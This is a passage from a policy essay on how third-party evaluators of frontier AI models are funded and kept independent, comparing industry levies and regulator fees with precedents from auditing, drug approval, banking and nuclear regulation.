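A ban on shares would not cover the joint products, and an ordinary cooling-off period might not apply to a Faculty evaluator who moved to the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, because she would still work for Accenture. A ban modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley could also miss much of the conflict if it covered only services that an auditor sells to its client, because Accenture also earns money by selling with Anthropic to other companies.

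Financial regulators have dealt with this kind of tie. In the 1990s, the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while its consultants earned money installing PeopleSoft's products for other businesses. The two companies also worked together on software. US rules prohibit close business relationships between auditors and their clients, and in 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months. Under a similar rule for AI, Accenture could not both evaluate Claude and sell it.

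Accenture might reply that it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one. A customer who gave up Claude might therefore buy an OpenAI product from Accenture, which weakens Accenture's motive to protect Anthropic in particular. But the OpenAI deal also creates a conflict if Accenture evaluates OpenAI, and gives the firm a reason to avoid any finding that would put customers off AI altogether.

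Anthropic may also have a say in what Faculty publishes. In October 2026, Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. If Anthropic treats Accenture as a new firm, Faculty will have less freedom to publish than Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for.

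Another measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but a small evaluator that had to send all its staff to one company would depend on that company for all its paid work. Applying the rule to individual staff rather than to the whole organization would protect secrets nearly as well and let the evaluator keep several clients.

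Anthropic has some good answers to its critics. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that its arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive. Anthropic is also talking to METR, which would use its own money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. But METR earns no money from selling Claude, so if both evaluators examined the same model and agreed, Accenture's sales would be a less likely explanation for a favourable report. Accenture could also separate Faculty's evaluators, their managers and their bonuses from the business group, and publish how much it earns from Claude. This would reduce the conflict, but the same shareholders would still own both businesses.

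### What the new laws require

Governments have begun to write their own rules for private evaluators. The table summarises six American measures as Kalkar and colleagues outlined them in November 2026, and the European Union's code of practice as Brundage and colleagues describe it. "Not outlined" means the outline does not cover the point, though the measure's full text may.

| Measure | Status | Who gets checked | Who chooses or approves the checker | Independence required |
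|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | Choice not outlined; auditors must be qualified professionals | Auditor must be an independent third party |
| **California SB 813** | Passed in September 2026; IVOs need state designation by 2028 | Nobody has to use an IVO | A state agency designates IVOs | IVO must demonstrate independence, expertise and documented methods |
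| **California AB 1405** | Companion to SB 813; registration by 2029 | The measure covers auditors, not developers | Auditors register with the state | Not outlined |
| **Connecticut HB 5222** | Passed in May 2026; pilot programme | AI systems, against risk standards set by the state | The state selects up to five IVOs | Not outlined |
| **FRONTIER AI Act** | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every six months | IVOs get licences through the Department of Commerce | Not outlined |
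| **Great American AI Act** | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Frontier models | Mainly CAISI would license IVOs | Not outlined |
| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Models of companies that sign | The company looks for a qualified evaluator | Evaluator must be independent and external |

None of these outlines specifies who pays. A developer that has to undergo an audit would normally hire and pay the auditor itself, as listed companies do, unless the law provides otherwise. A licence therefore limits which auditors Calder can choose but leaves the company-pays model in place.

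The definition of independence will affect which firms can serve as auditors. Accenture qualifies to audit Anthropic if an "independent" auditor only has to be a separate company, but not if the auditor must have no other significant business with the developer. Ohio has considered a voluntary licence for IVOs that can demonstrate independence from the AI industry as a whole. A strict reading of that requirement could exclude any firm that earns most of its income from AI companies, including a specialist evaluator that has no other customers.

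Only the Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act clearly require developers to undergo regular checks. The Illinois requirement doesn't take effect until 2028, and the federal bill had not become law. Under California's SB 813, Calder could choose not to use an IVO. The EU code expects signatories to get outside evaluations, but makes an allowance for those that can't find a qualified evaluator. The allowance is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies a reason not to search hard for one. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta had not signed the code.

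The six-month cycle in the FRONTIER AI Act suits a technology that changes so quickly, but if Calder could choose a different IVO for each check, it would have ten opportunities to switch in five years, compared with five under a yearly requirement. A rule that fixed the appointment for several years would allow frequent checks without the IVO risking dismissal after each one.

### Would developers shop for lenient auditors?

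Scholl's objection that IVOs would compete on speed and price applies even if the government licenses them, because credit rating agencies had government approval too. The liability protection strengthens his objection, because Calder would get the same legal benefit from a strict IVO as from a lenient one. The strict IVO might find a fault that delayed Tern by a month. If that delay would cost $10 million in lost sales, Calder would have good reason to hire the lenient IVO even at twice the price.

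Scholl also doubts Freedman's claim that IVOs would "insulate the facts" from politics. He points out that vaccines are safe, yet political fights over them continue. He is right that a licence can't keep politics out of AI testing. But Fathom's model could still be an improvement if private experts measured how often Tern breaks into a network and elected officials decided what rate was too high.

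The threat of losing its licence would deter an IVO from being lenient only if somebody rechecks its audits and the government is willing to act. Revoking one licence would do little damage if there were 20 IVOs, but if there were only three, it would remove a third of the country's auditors, and a government might hesitate, as governments have with the large accounting firms. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a six-month ban on new clients, would be easier to impose and therefore more believable.

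A better answer would be for the law to withdraw Calder's protection from lawsuits if its IVO had skipped tests that a competent auditor would have done. Calder would then have a reason to pay for a careful audit, because a careless one wouldn't protect it when it was sued. The rule would have to excuse honest mistakes, or developers would see little benefit in taking part. Courts would also need an agreed standard for what a competent audit includes, which the field doesn't yet have.

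Standard contracts would give companies fewer opportunities to shop for auditors. Brundage and colleagues want common terms on access, independence and reporting, so that Calder couldn't choose an auditor for requesting the least access. Calder could still choose one whose past reports were lenient in close cases.

The law can also make it embarrassing to change auditors. When a US-listed company dismisses its accountants, it must promptly disclose the dismissal and any recent disagreements with them over its accounts. If Calder had to reveal that it dropped its IVO after a dispute about Tern's hacking ability, customers and regulators would want to know the details. Calder could avoid this by choosing a lenient IVO from the start, so the rule would do most to protect an IVO that had already shown it was strict.

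If a public body or an independent fund assigned the auditor, Calder could not shop for one. Scholl worries that IVOs would then stop inventing better tests. Under the present model, however, a better test attracts customers only if developers want to find more faults in their own products. Many do before release, while they can still fix the faults quietly, but fewer would pay extra for an auditor that finds more faults and then publishes them.

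## How would a mandatory fee on AI companies pay for oversight?

If a public body or an independent fund chose Tern's auditor, somebody would still have to pay for the audit. Under a pooled levy, Calder and its rivals would cover the cost, but none of them could choose a lenient auditor or withhold payment after a harsh report. In the Gujarat trial, too, plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

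Kalkar and colleagues use the economics of safety regulation to justify charging the industry. A company that does something risky knows more about the risk than anyone else, but it may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. A levy makes the company pay for some of that work, so that taxpayers who may never use its product don't have to.

A levy differs from a fee for service, which Calder would pay a regulator for handling its own application. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* suggests that fees from regulated companies could fund a new US regulator, as they partly fund the Food and Drug Administration, but it does not specify which kind of fee. The choice matters because a regulator that charged only for applications would lose income whenever companies released fewer models, even if the models already in use still needed checking.

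### From the bill to the report

Kalkar and colleagues describe how money could pass from developers to IVOs, the licensed private bodies that would check AI systems. A new designation body would decide which IVOs are competent and review their work. A new fund administrator would collect the money, assign IVOs to companies and pay the IVOs. The administrator would sit under the designation body but have its own governors, who could not come from developers or IVOs.

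A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees. The administrator would then calculate Calder's charge from the work its models were likely to need, which would depend partly on how much they had changed and how hard they were to test. A sliding scale would keep the charge in proportion to the size of the firm. Because a major change to Tern could raise the bill, Calder would have a reason to call the change minor, so someone other than Calder would have to decide how large it was.

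Calder would pay in advance, and the administrator could take legal action if it didn't. By the time an IVO wrote its report on Tern, Calder's money would already be in the fund. The administrator would divide the fund among five accounts:

- Core verification pays for the IVOs' ordinary evaluations.
- A protected reserve pays for repeating tests and responding to incidents.
- An account for shared methods and new entrants gives grants for training and for tests that any IVO can use.
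- Public reporting pays for compiling and publishing combined findings.
- Administration and oversight covers running costs, appeals and financial audits.

The protected reserve may do the most to keep IVOs honest. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test, so an IVO that went easy on Tern would risk being caught. But Kalkar and colleagues don't propose a size for each account, and an administrator short of money might cut repeat tests first, because no developer would be waiting for them. A law could prevent this by reserving a minimum share of the fund for repeat tests, such as a tenth.

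IVOs that wanted to evaluate Tern would submit plans to a committee whose members serve fixed terms. The committee would reject any IVO that lacked the skills, staff or security for the work before comparing prices. Calder could object that an IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not name a replacement. A committee can match an evaluator's skills to the model better than a lottery can, but it can also have favourites, so Kalkar and colleagues want published rules and rotation among qualified IVOs.

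The administrator would pay the IVO in stages, for example when it finished collecting data, delivered its evidence and submitted its assessment. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, so it would have no financial reason to flatter Calder or exaggerate its failures. If Calder refused to provide the records, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence, and Calder would not pass. The administrator would still need to pay the IVO, or the IVO would have a reason to accept whatever Calder offered.

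The full findings would go to Calder, the designation body, and any regulator or court that needed them. The public would get an assurance statement and anonymous results combined from many evaluations. Readers could therefore learn less about Tern than they have learned about some real models from METR's published reports. A levy changes who pays for a report, so the law would have to settle separately how much of it the public can read.

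This arrangement would also make every IVO dependent on one customer. An IVO that lost the administrator's favour could lose nearly all its work, whereas today it can look for another developer. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not easily reward the ones it liked. But it would consider the designation body's reviews when choosing IVOs, and that body would see all the findings. If the designation body's leaders wanted reassuring or alarming reports, evaluators would probably notice.

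### Compulsory and voluntary funds

The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants mandatory fees, but it would give the money to a regulator that hires outside evaluators. It suggests that developers above some threshold might pay part of the regulator's costs, so public money could cover the rest. Its plan needs fewer new institutions than Kalkar and colleagues' fund, but the regulator would both choose the evaluators and decide how to act on their findings.

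The AI Assessment Fund that Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press would be voluntary. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have to stop working with a company after a set period.

| | Ada Lovelace Institute | Koivula and Tlaie | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
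| **Compulsory** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Who pays** | Developers above a threshold, perhaps with public money | Leading AI companies, perhaps with donations | Frontier developers at first, later also companies that adopt AI |
| **Basis of the charge** | Not specified | For example, 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI | Expected workload, on a sliding scale |
| **Who hires the evaluator** | The regulator | The fund | The fund administrator |

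A voluntary fund could start sooner because it wouldn't need legislation. It would also stop individual evaluators from depending on individual companies, as long as all the companies kept paying. But if one company supplied half of the fund's income, it could threaten to leave after a harsh report. The fund's managers would then face the same pressure as an auditor that might lose its largest client, and they could pass that pressure on to every evaluator they hire.

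Long funding commitments would help protect evaluators' independence. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta pays for its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put the money into an irrevocable trust, starting with $130 million over six years, so it cannot take the money back after a decision it dislikes. Meta can still decline to add more, and the board cannot continue for long without its money. A similar trust for AI evaluators would protect them for a few years at a time.

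### Dividing a $300 million bill

A law that makes companies pay for oversight has to divide the cost among them. For example, three invented companies, Calder, Marlow and Sable, might have annual revenues of $5 billion, $70 billion and $65 billion, for a total of $140 billion. If oversight costs $300 million a year and they share the cost by revenue, Calder pays 5/140 of it, or about $11 million.

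| Company | Annual revenue | Shared by revenue | Equal shares | Half equally, half by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marlow** | $70 billion | $150 million | $100 million | $125 million |
| **Sable** | $65 billion | $139 million | $100 million | $120 million |
| **Calder** | $5 billion | $11 million | $100 million | $55 million |

Equal shares would save Marlow $50 million and Sable about $39 million, and Calder would pay the whole difference. Calder's charge would rise from 0.2% of its revenue to 2%, while Marlow would pay 0.14%. The two larger companies could therefore support a levy in public while lobbying for equal shares, which would weaken a smaller competitor.

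Equal shares do have some justification. If Tern is as capable as the rivals' models, testing it may cost just as much, and under revenue shares Marlow and Sable would pay for most of that work. A mixed formula is a compromise, but it would still charge Calder $55 million, or 1.1% of its revenue. Revenue shares seem better to me for frontier AI, because the main purpose of a levy is to pay for oversight without determining which companies survive.

 

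A revenue threshold can protect companies much smaller than Calder. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit large, established companies. If only companies with revenue above $500 million had to pay, a start-up would owe nothing. But a company with revenue of $501 million would owe about $1.1 million, which would give it a reason to stay just below the threshold. Applying the fee only to revenue above $500 million would cut its bill to about $2,000.

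A small company exempt from the fee could still be inspected. A developer with little revenue may train a dangerous model, and the fund could use larger companies' fees to pay for testing it. Under the company-pays model, the same developer would have to pay $500,000 for an audit.

Companies may pass the charge on to their users, although Kalkar and colleagues want developers to bear it. If companies split the levy in proportion to revenue, each pays about 0.2% of its revenue, so a $20 monthly subscription would rise by about four cents. If they split it equally, Calder would have to add 40 cents and might lose customers to Marlow, which would have to add only three. Passing on the charge does not make the evaluators less independent, because users don't choose them either.

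### Setting the budget: the fee behind the PCAOB

The hypothetical $300 million is close to the size of a real fee. The PCAOB, the US overseer of company auditors, is funded mainly by an "accounting support fee". According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*, the fee for 2026 is $306 million. Listed companies owe $280.3 million, and broker-dealers, which trade securities, owe $25.7 million. Kalkar and colleagues note that a company that fails to pay faces legal action.

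This is a good precedent for collecting a levy but not for assigning evaluators. The fee pays for inspections of auditors, but listed companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. An AI levy that copied it exactly would fund a body to inspect auditors and still let Calder hire whichever auditor it liked.

The SEC controls how much the PCAOB can charge, as its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes. The PCAOB outlined its plans in March 2025, received guidance, submitted a draft budget and got the SEC's response in November. It adopted the budget in December, and the SEC approved it in January 2026. By law, the total fee cannot exceed the expenses that the PCAOB may recover through it.

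Outside approval of its budget addresses the worry that an overseer with a guaranteed income will keep growing, but it also lets politicians shrink the overseer. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and the fee fell by nearly a fifth. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, called oversight of the PCAOB "a crucial check" on its authority and compared the fee to a tax on public companies.

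Automatic cuts to federal spending apply to the PCAOB even though companies fund it. The cuts withhold $20.6 million in 2026, but the effect is small because $22.8 million withheld in 2025 becomes available again. A new AI overseer would have no money from an earlier year to offset the cuts in its first year. A law that creates a levy could exempt the fund from such cuts.

Koivula and Tlaie would avoid yearly negotiations by tying contributions to capital spending. They estimate that 0.05% of a leading company's capital spending would be $10 million to $50 million. The fund would then grow with the industry, but not necessarily with the amount of oversight needed. If Calder rented its computers instead of buying them, most of the cost would not count as capital spending, so Calder might contribute very little despite having a model as powerful as Marlow's.

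The Ada Lovelace Institute wants an AI regulator to have at least as much money as regulators of other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. In the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had around £90 million and 700 staff. These figures can help check whether a proposed budget is realistic, but an estimate of the tests, people and computing that AI oversight needs would be a better basis for the fee.

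### The EU's fee on large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies that run very large online platforms and search engines to pay for their supervision by the European Commission. In 2025 this supervision cost €42.56 million and took the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission was supervising 24 services at the end of that year, so the average cost was about €1.8 million per service.

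The rules for dividing the cost are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023). Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year. It gives each service a coefficient, U, that depends on its average number of monthly users in the EU, and a second number, T, for the fraction of the year in which the service was subject to supervision. In simplified form, the charge before any cap is:

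charge = total cost × (U × T for this service) ÷ (the sum of U × T for all services)

The Commission then caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If the company belongs to a group with combined accounts, the cap is based on the group's profit. Companies below their caps have to make up any shortfall this creates.

Suppose supervision costs €12 million and three platforms, all supervised for the whole year, have coefficients of 3, 2 and 1. They would owe €6 million, €4 million and €2 million. If the platform that owes €4 million made a loss, its cap is zero and it pays nothing. The other two split its share in the ratio 3 to 1, so their charges rise to €9 million and €3 million. Those charges are within their caps only if their profits are at least €18 billion and €6 billion.

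By the end of each year, the Commission collects the money it expects to spend the next year, and it charges interest on late payments. If it spends less than it estimated, it reduces a later bill. Companies can therefore compare the charge with the actual cost, and the Commission gains nothing in the long run by overestimating.

### Why a cap on profit suits AI badly

A frontier developer can have billions of dollars in revenue and still make a loss, because it spends even more on computers and staff for its next model. If Calder had $5 billion in revenue and spent $9 billion, the EU's cap would reduce its charge to zero, even though the $11 million it would owe if fees were based on revenue shares is only about 0.1% of its spending. The heavy investment behind Calder's loss may also be what makes its models need more oversight.

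The cap would also favour independent developers over those that belong to profitable groups. Marlow would have to pay if its parent company made large profits from advertising, while Sable could owe nothing if it made a loss on the same amount of AI work. If all three companies made losses, nobody would cover the cost.

A fee capped at 0.05% of profit might not raise enough even from profitable companies, since a $300 million budget would require combined profits of at least $600 billion. The EU's cap works with a budget of tens of millions of euros and several very profitable platforms, but an AI levy would need a higher rate or a different base. For example, if companies owed equal shares, a cap of 0.5% of revenue would limit Calder's payment to $25 million and still let the fund collect full shares from Marlow and Sable.

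Meta and TikTok challenged the EU fee in court, arguing that it fell too heavily on profitable companies and spared loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their 2023 fees, but for a different reason. The Commission had put its method for counting users in the decisions it sent to each company, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025). The court found that the method was so important to the calculation that it belonged in a delegated act, a set of general rules that the Commission adopts under powers in the main law.

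The court found no error in the companies' obligation to pay. It also kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could correct the method. The Commission has appealed, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026).

The sums were small for these companies. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). AI companies might fight harder over a charge of $150 million. A legislature could reduce the risk by defining revenue or users in the law itself, and by requiring companies to pay while a case continues. Otherwise, Marlow could sue and withhold half the fund's income for years.

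### New York's charge on frontier developers

New York has already decided to charge AI developers for oversight. The governor signed its amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive developers' safety reports and enforce their filing duties.

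Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the department charges large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious safety incidents, but they don't pay the charge.

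The act does not specify what the shares are proportional to, and that choice could matter as much as the size of the budget. If Marlow belonged to a group with $400 billion in revenue and the department counted all of it, Marlow would owe about $255 million of the invented $300 million bill instead of $150 million. Calder's charge would fall from $11 million to about $3 million. The office may settle the question when it writes rules to implement the act, but the EU case shows the risk of leaving an essential part of the formula until later.

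The fee funds the office, not outside evaluators. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act doesn't have the state assign or pay those evaluators. If Calder does business in New York, it will pay the fee and can still choose and pay its own evaluator. No single developer will be able to defund the state office, but the people who test the models may remain as dependent on developers' money as before.

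A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. One that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. If a company pays late, the office can demand an amount equal to the unpaid charge. The wording is not entirely clear on whether the company would owe this in addition to the original charge. If it wouldn't, it loses little by paying late.

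The act also covers companies based elsewhere if their models operate even partly in New York. This is a sensible way to reach foreign developers, because a company that wants customers in a place has a reason to pay the charge. The EU's platform fee similarly applies to American and Chinese companies with many European users. The charge is harder to collect from a foreign developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download and has no office, staff or bank account in the state. A government could instead charge the cloud companies that sell access to the model, but people who ran it on their own computers would pay nothing towards its oversight.

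Developers that operate in many places could also pay several times for the same work. If New York, the EU and a federal agency each spent $2 million testing Tern for hacking ability, Calder and its rivals would pay $6 million for three similar tests. Some repetition is useful, because one team may find a fault that another misses. But governments could share the results and cost of routine tests, and spend the savings on risks nobody has examined yet.

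## Does a regulator funded by industry fees stay independent?

A compulsory fee stops Calder, the invented developer, from withholding money after a harsh report on its model Tern. But Calder may still influence the regulator. It may be able to choose among several regulators, or bargain with one whose power to charge fees is about to expire. The regulator's income may also depend on how quickly it works.

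Suppose two agencies can license Tern, and each is funded by fees from the companies it supervises. Calder has to pay one of them $11 million a year but can switch to the other, so both have a reason to be easy to deal with. If there is only one agency, and its power to charge fees expires every five years, Calder and its rivals can support renewal in exchange for concessions, which might include a promise to decide on every model within 30 days. An examiner who noticed something odd on day 28 would then have to rush or put the agency's next renewal at risk.

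### What drug companies' fees bought

Until 1992, taxes paid for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and the reviews were slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year made companies pay a fee when they applied for approval and annual fees for drugs already on sale. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The company owes this fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, so the fee does not reward the FDA for approving it.

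In return, the FDA agreed to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008), and Congress shortened this to 10 months in 1997. The threat worked mainly through the renewal of the FDA's power to collect fees. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explains that no law required the FDA to meet the deadlines, but Congress tied renewal to how well it met them.

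The Government Accountability Office (2002), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that industry fees had let the FDA increase its number of drug reviewers by 77% in eight years. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at 56,000 years at most, though they counted only drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons.

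The FDA now depends heavily on industry fees. In 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million it planned to spend on reviewing new drugs. In recent years, fees have covered about two thirds of its spending on human drugs and nearly half of its whole budget. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, cites a 2022 estimate that fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. That figure fits the drug programme better than the whole agency, which also oversees food and pays for that work mostly with tax money.

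The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over the size of the fees, what they will pay for and which targets the agency must meet. Congress then votes on the result. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA would have to prepare to lay off thousands of people and companies would wait longer for decisions on their applications, so both sides have a strong reason to agree. Patients can't put similar pressure on the FDA. The AI Now Institute reports that the FDA meets with industry far more often than with the public, and that it regularly tells companies how it used their fees and whether it met its deadlines.

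The AI Now Institute considers this reporting a significant weakness. I find it less worrying than the bargaining, which can determine what the regulator looks for. Anyone who pays a compulsory charge can reasonably ask how the regulator spent it. Under the 1992 law, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs faster but not on monitoring the safety of drugs after approval. Congress loosened this restriction in 2002 and removed most of what remained in 2007, three years after the painkiller Vioxx left the market because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

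An AI fee could have the same fault. Developers want quick decisions before release, so they might pay for examiners to test Tern but resist paying for studies of how criminals use it a year later. A law could prevent this by letting the regulator spend the fee on any of its duties.

### Were drugs approved just before a deadline less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, led the best-known research on the FDA's deadlines. Using approval dates going back to 1950, he found that after the 1992 law, the FDA abruptly began approving unusually many drugs just before the deadline. The FDA could also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more data, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that reviewers were careless.

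Carpenter and two colleagues therefore examined the later safety records of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. About 14% of the 97 drugs it approved in the two months before its review deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the other 216. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning.

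The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter had put fewer than a third in that group, so the two sides must have classified the drugs differently.

Carpenter then corrected his data. He admitted omitting four or five black box warnings and said the FDA had itself missed "a whole bunch", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

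Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100. But if just four of those 13 drugs had belonged in the second group, the rates would have been about 11% and 7%, so the argument over a few dates and warnings mattered to the result.

The drugs approved just before the deadline may also have been riskier to begin with. If reviewers clear the easy drugs in six months and argue about the doubtful ones until the last week, the drugs approved in that week will be riskier under any deadline. Carpenter's analysis partly accounts for this, because his comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had the longest reviews.

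In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published another analysis linking deadlines to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that it left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear errors. Lanthier and Nardinelli worked for the FDA, so they were defending their own agency, but Carpenter had already had to correct one data set.

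The Government Accountability Office found that 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. The fees don't seem to have made new drugs much more dangerous on the whole. More plausibly, a deadline led reviewers to approve some doubtful drugs too soon, which a deadline could do even if taxes paid for the reviews.

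An AI law could charge companies fees without holding the regulator to fixed deadlines. It could set a 30-day target for each review and pause the count whenever examiners found something serious or the company was late with its records. The regulator's income should not depend on whether it meets the target.

### Banks that could choose their regulator

American banks have long been able to choose their main regulator, because it depends on the type of charter they hold. Until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks with a federal charter and relied on fees from the institutions it supervised. A bank could leave by changing its charter, and the OTS would lose that bank's fees.

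One of those banks, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate subcommittee report. From 2004 to 2008, OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, but the agency did not make the bank fix its lending. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in US history.

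The OTS's treatment of IndyMac, a mortgage lender, was even harder to defend. In May 2008 a senior OTS official allowed IndyMac to count $18 million as if it had received the money by the end of March. This let the bank keep its official status as "well capitalized". The bank failed two months later. In 2010 Congress voted to abolish the OTS.

These cases suggest that funding a regulator through industry fees is risky when firms can choose their regulator, but they can't prove it. Banks under other regulators also failed or needed rescuing in 2008, and an agency can make bad decisions for reasons unrelated to its funding.

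Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, found a way to separate the effect of fees from the effect of a bank's size. Federal regulators charged large banks more than small ones, but the rate on additional assets fell above certain sizes. For example, a bank might pay $100 per million dollars of assets up to $1 billion and $80 for each further million, so its fee would rise more slowly above $1 billion. Nothing else about banks should change suddenly at that size, so if the regulator's leniency also starts to rise more slowly there, the fee is the most likely cause. Kisin and Manela found that regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid higher fees. The method is convincing for banks near those sizes but less informative about a much larger bank like Washington Mutual.

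*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used a natural experiment to compare state and federal bank examiners almost directly. State and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. The study could therefore compare their ratings of the same bank a year or so apart, and the bank could not time its examinations to get the more lenient regulator.

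Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital against losses. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones.

State regulators usually depend on fees from the banks they supervise, and a bank can leave by switching to a national charter. The federal examiners in this study came from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which did not charge these banks for examinations. But fees may not explain why the state examiners were lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for explanations based on self-interest, including hopes of a job in banking. They linked the leniency to state officials' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to a lack of resources. An examiner who knows that a downgrade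 will cut lending to nearby businesses may hesitate to issue one, even if the bank pays no fees.

The same schedule could help an AI regulator notice if it is being lenient. If two public teams took turns examining successive versions of Tern, and one team nearly always rated it safer, the government would have reason to ask why. It would have to allow for real changes between versions, which are likely to be larger than a bank's changes from one year to the next.

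### Nuclear plants, which have only one regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all its budget from the industry. The owner of a reactor pays an annual fee of more than $5 million, plus an hourly rate for the NRC's work on the owner's applications. Unlike a savings bank, the owner cannot switch to another regulator.

Congress also decides how much the NRC may spend, so the commission can't expand by billing more hours. If one applicant needs more work and pays more, the other fees can fall. The commission therefore gains little from being slow with an applicant or lenient toward it.

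Even so, the NRC has sometimes put an owner's costs ahead of safety. In autumn 2001, its staff worried about cracks at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and wanted the reactor shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the spring, and the two sides settled on mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the commission had agreed to the delay largely to reduce the cost to the owner.

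The owner could not have moved to another regulator or refused to pay, but officials still sympathized with a company facing an expensive shutdown. Officials at an AI regulator might feel the same sympathy if Calder said that delaying Tern by a month would cost the company $10 million.

The industry can also influence the NRC through Congress, which in 2019 capped the annual fee for operating reactors. In May 2025, a presidential order tied the NRC's fees to its speed. It told the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it could recover. Applicants would not pay for any work beyond the cap. This gives the commission a reason to stop asking questions, even though the order came from the president and companies still cannot choose another regulator.

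### Hassabis's plan for an AI standards body

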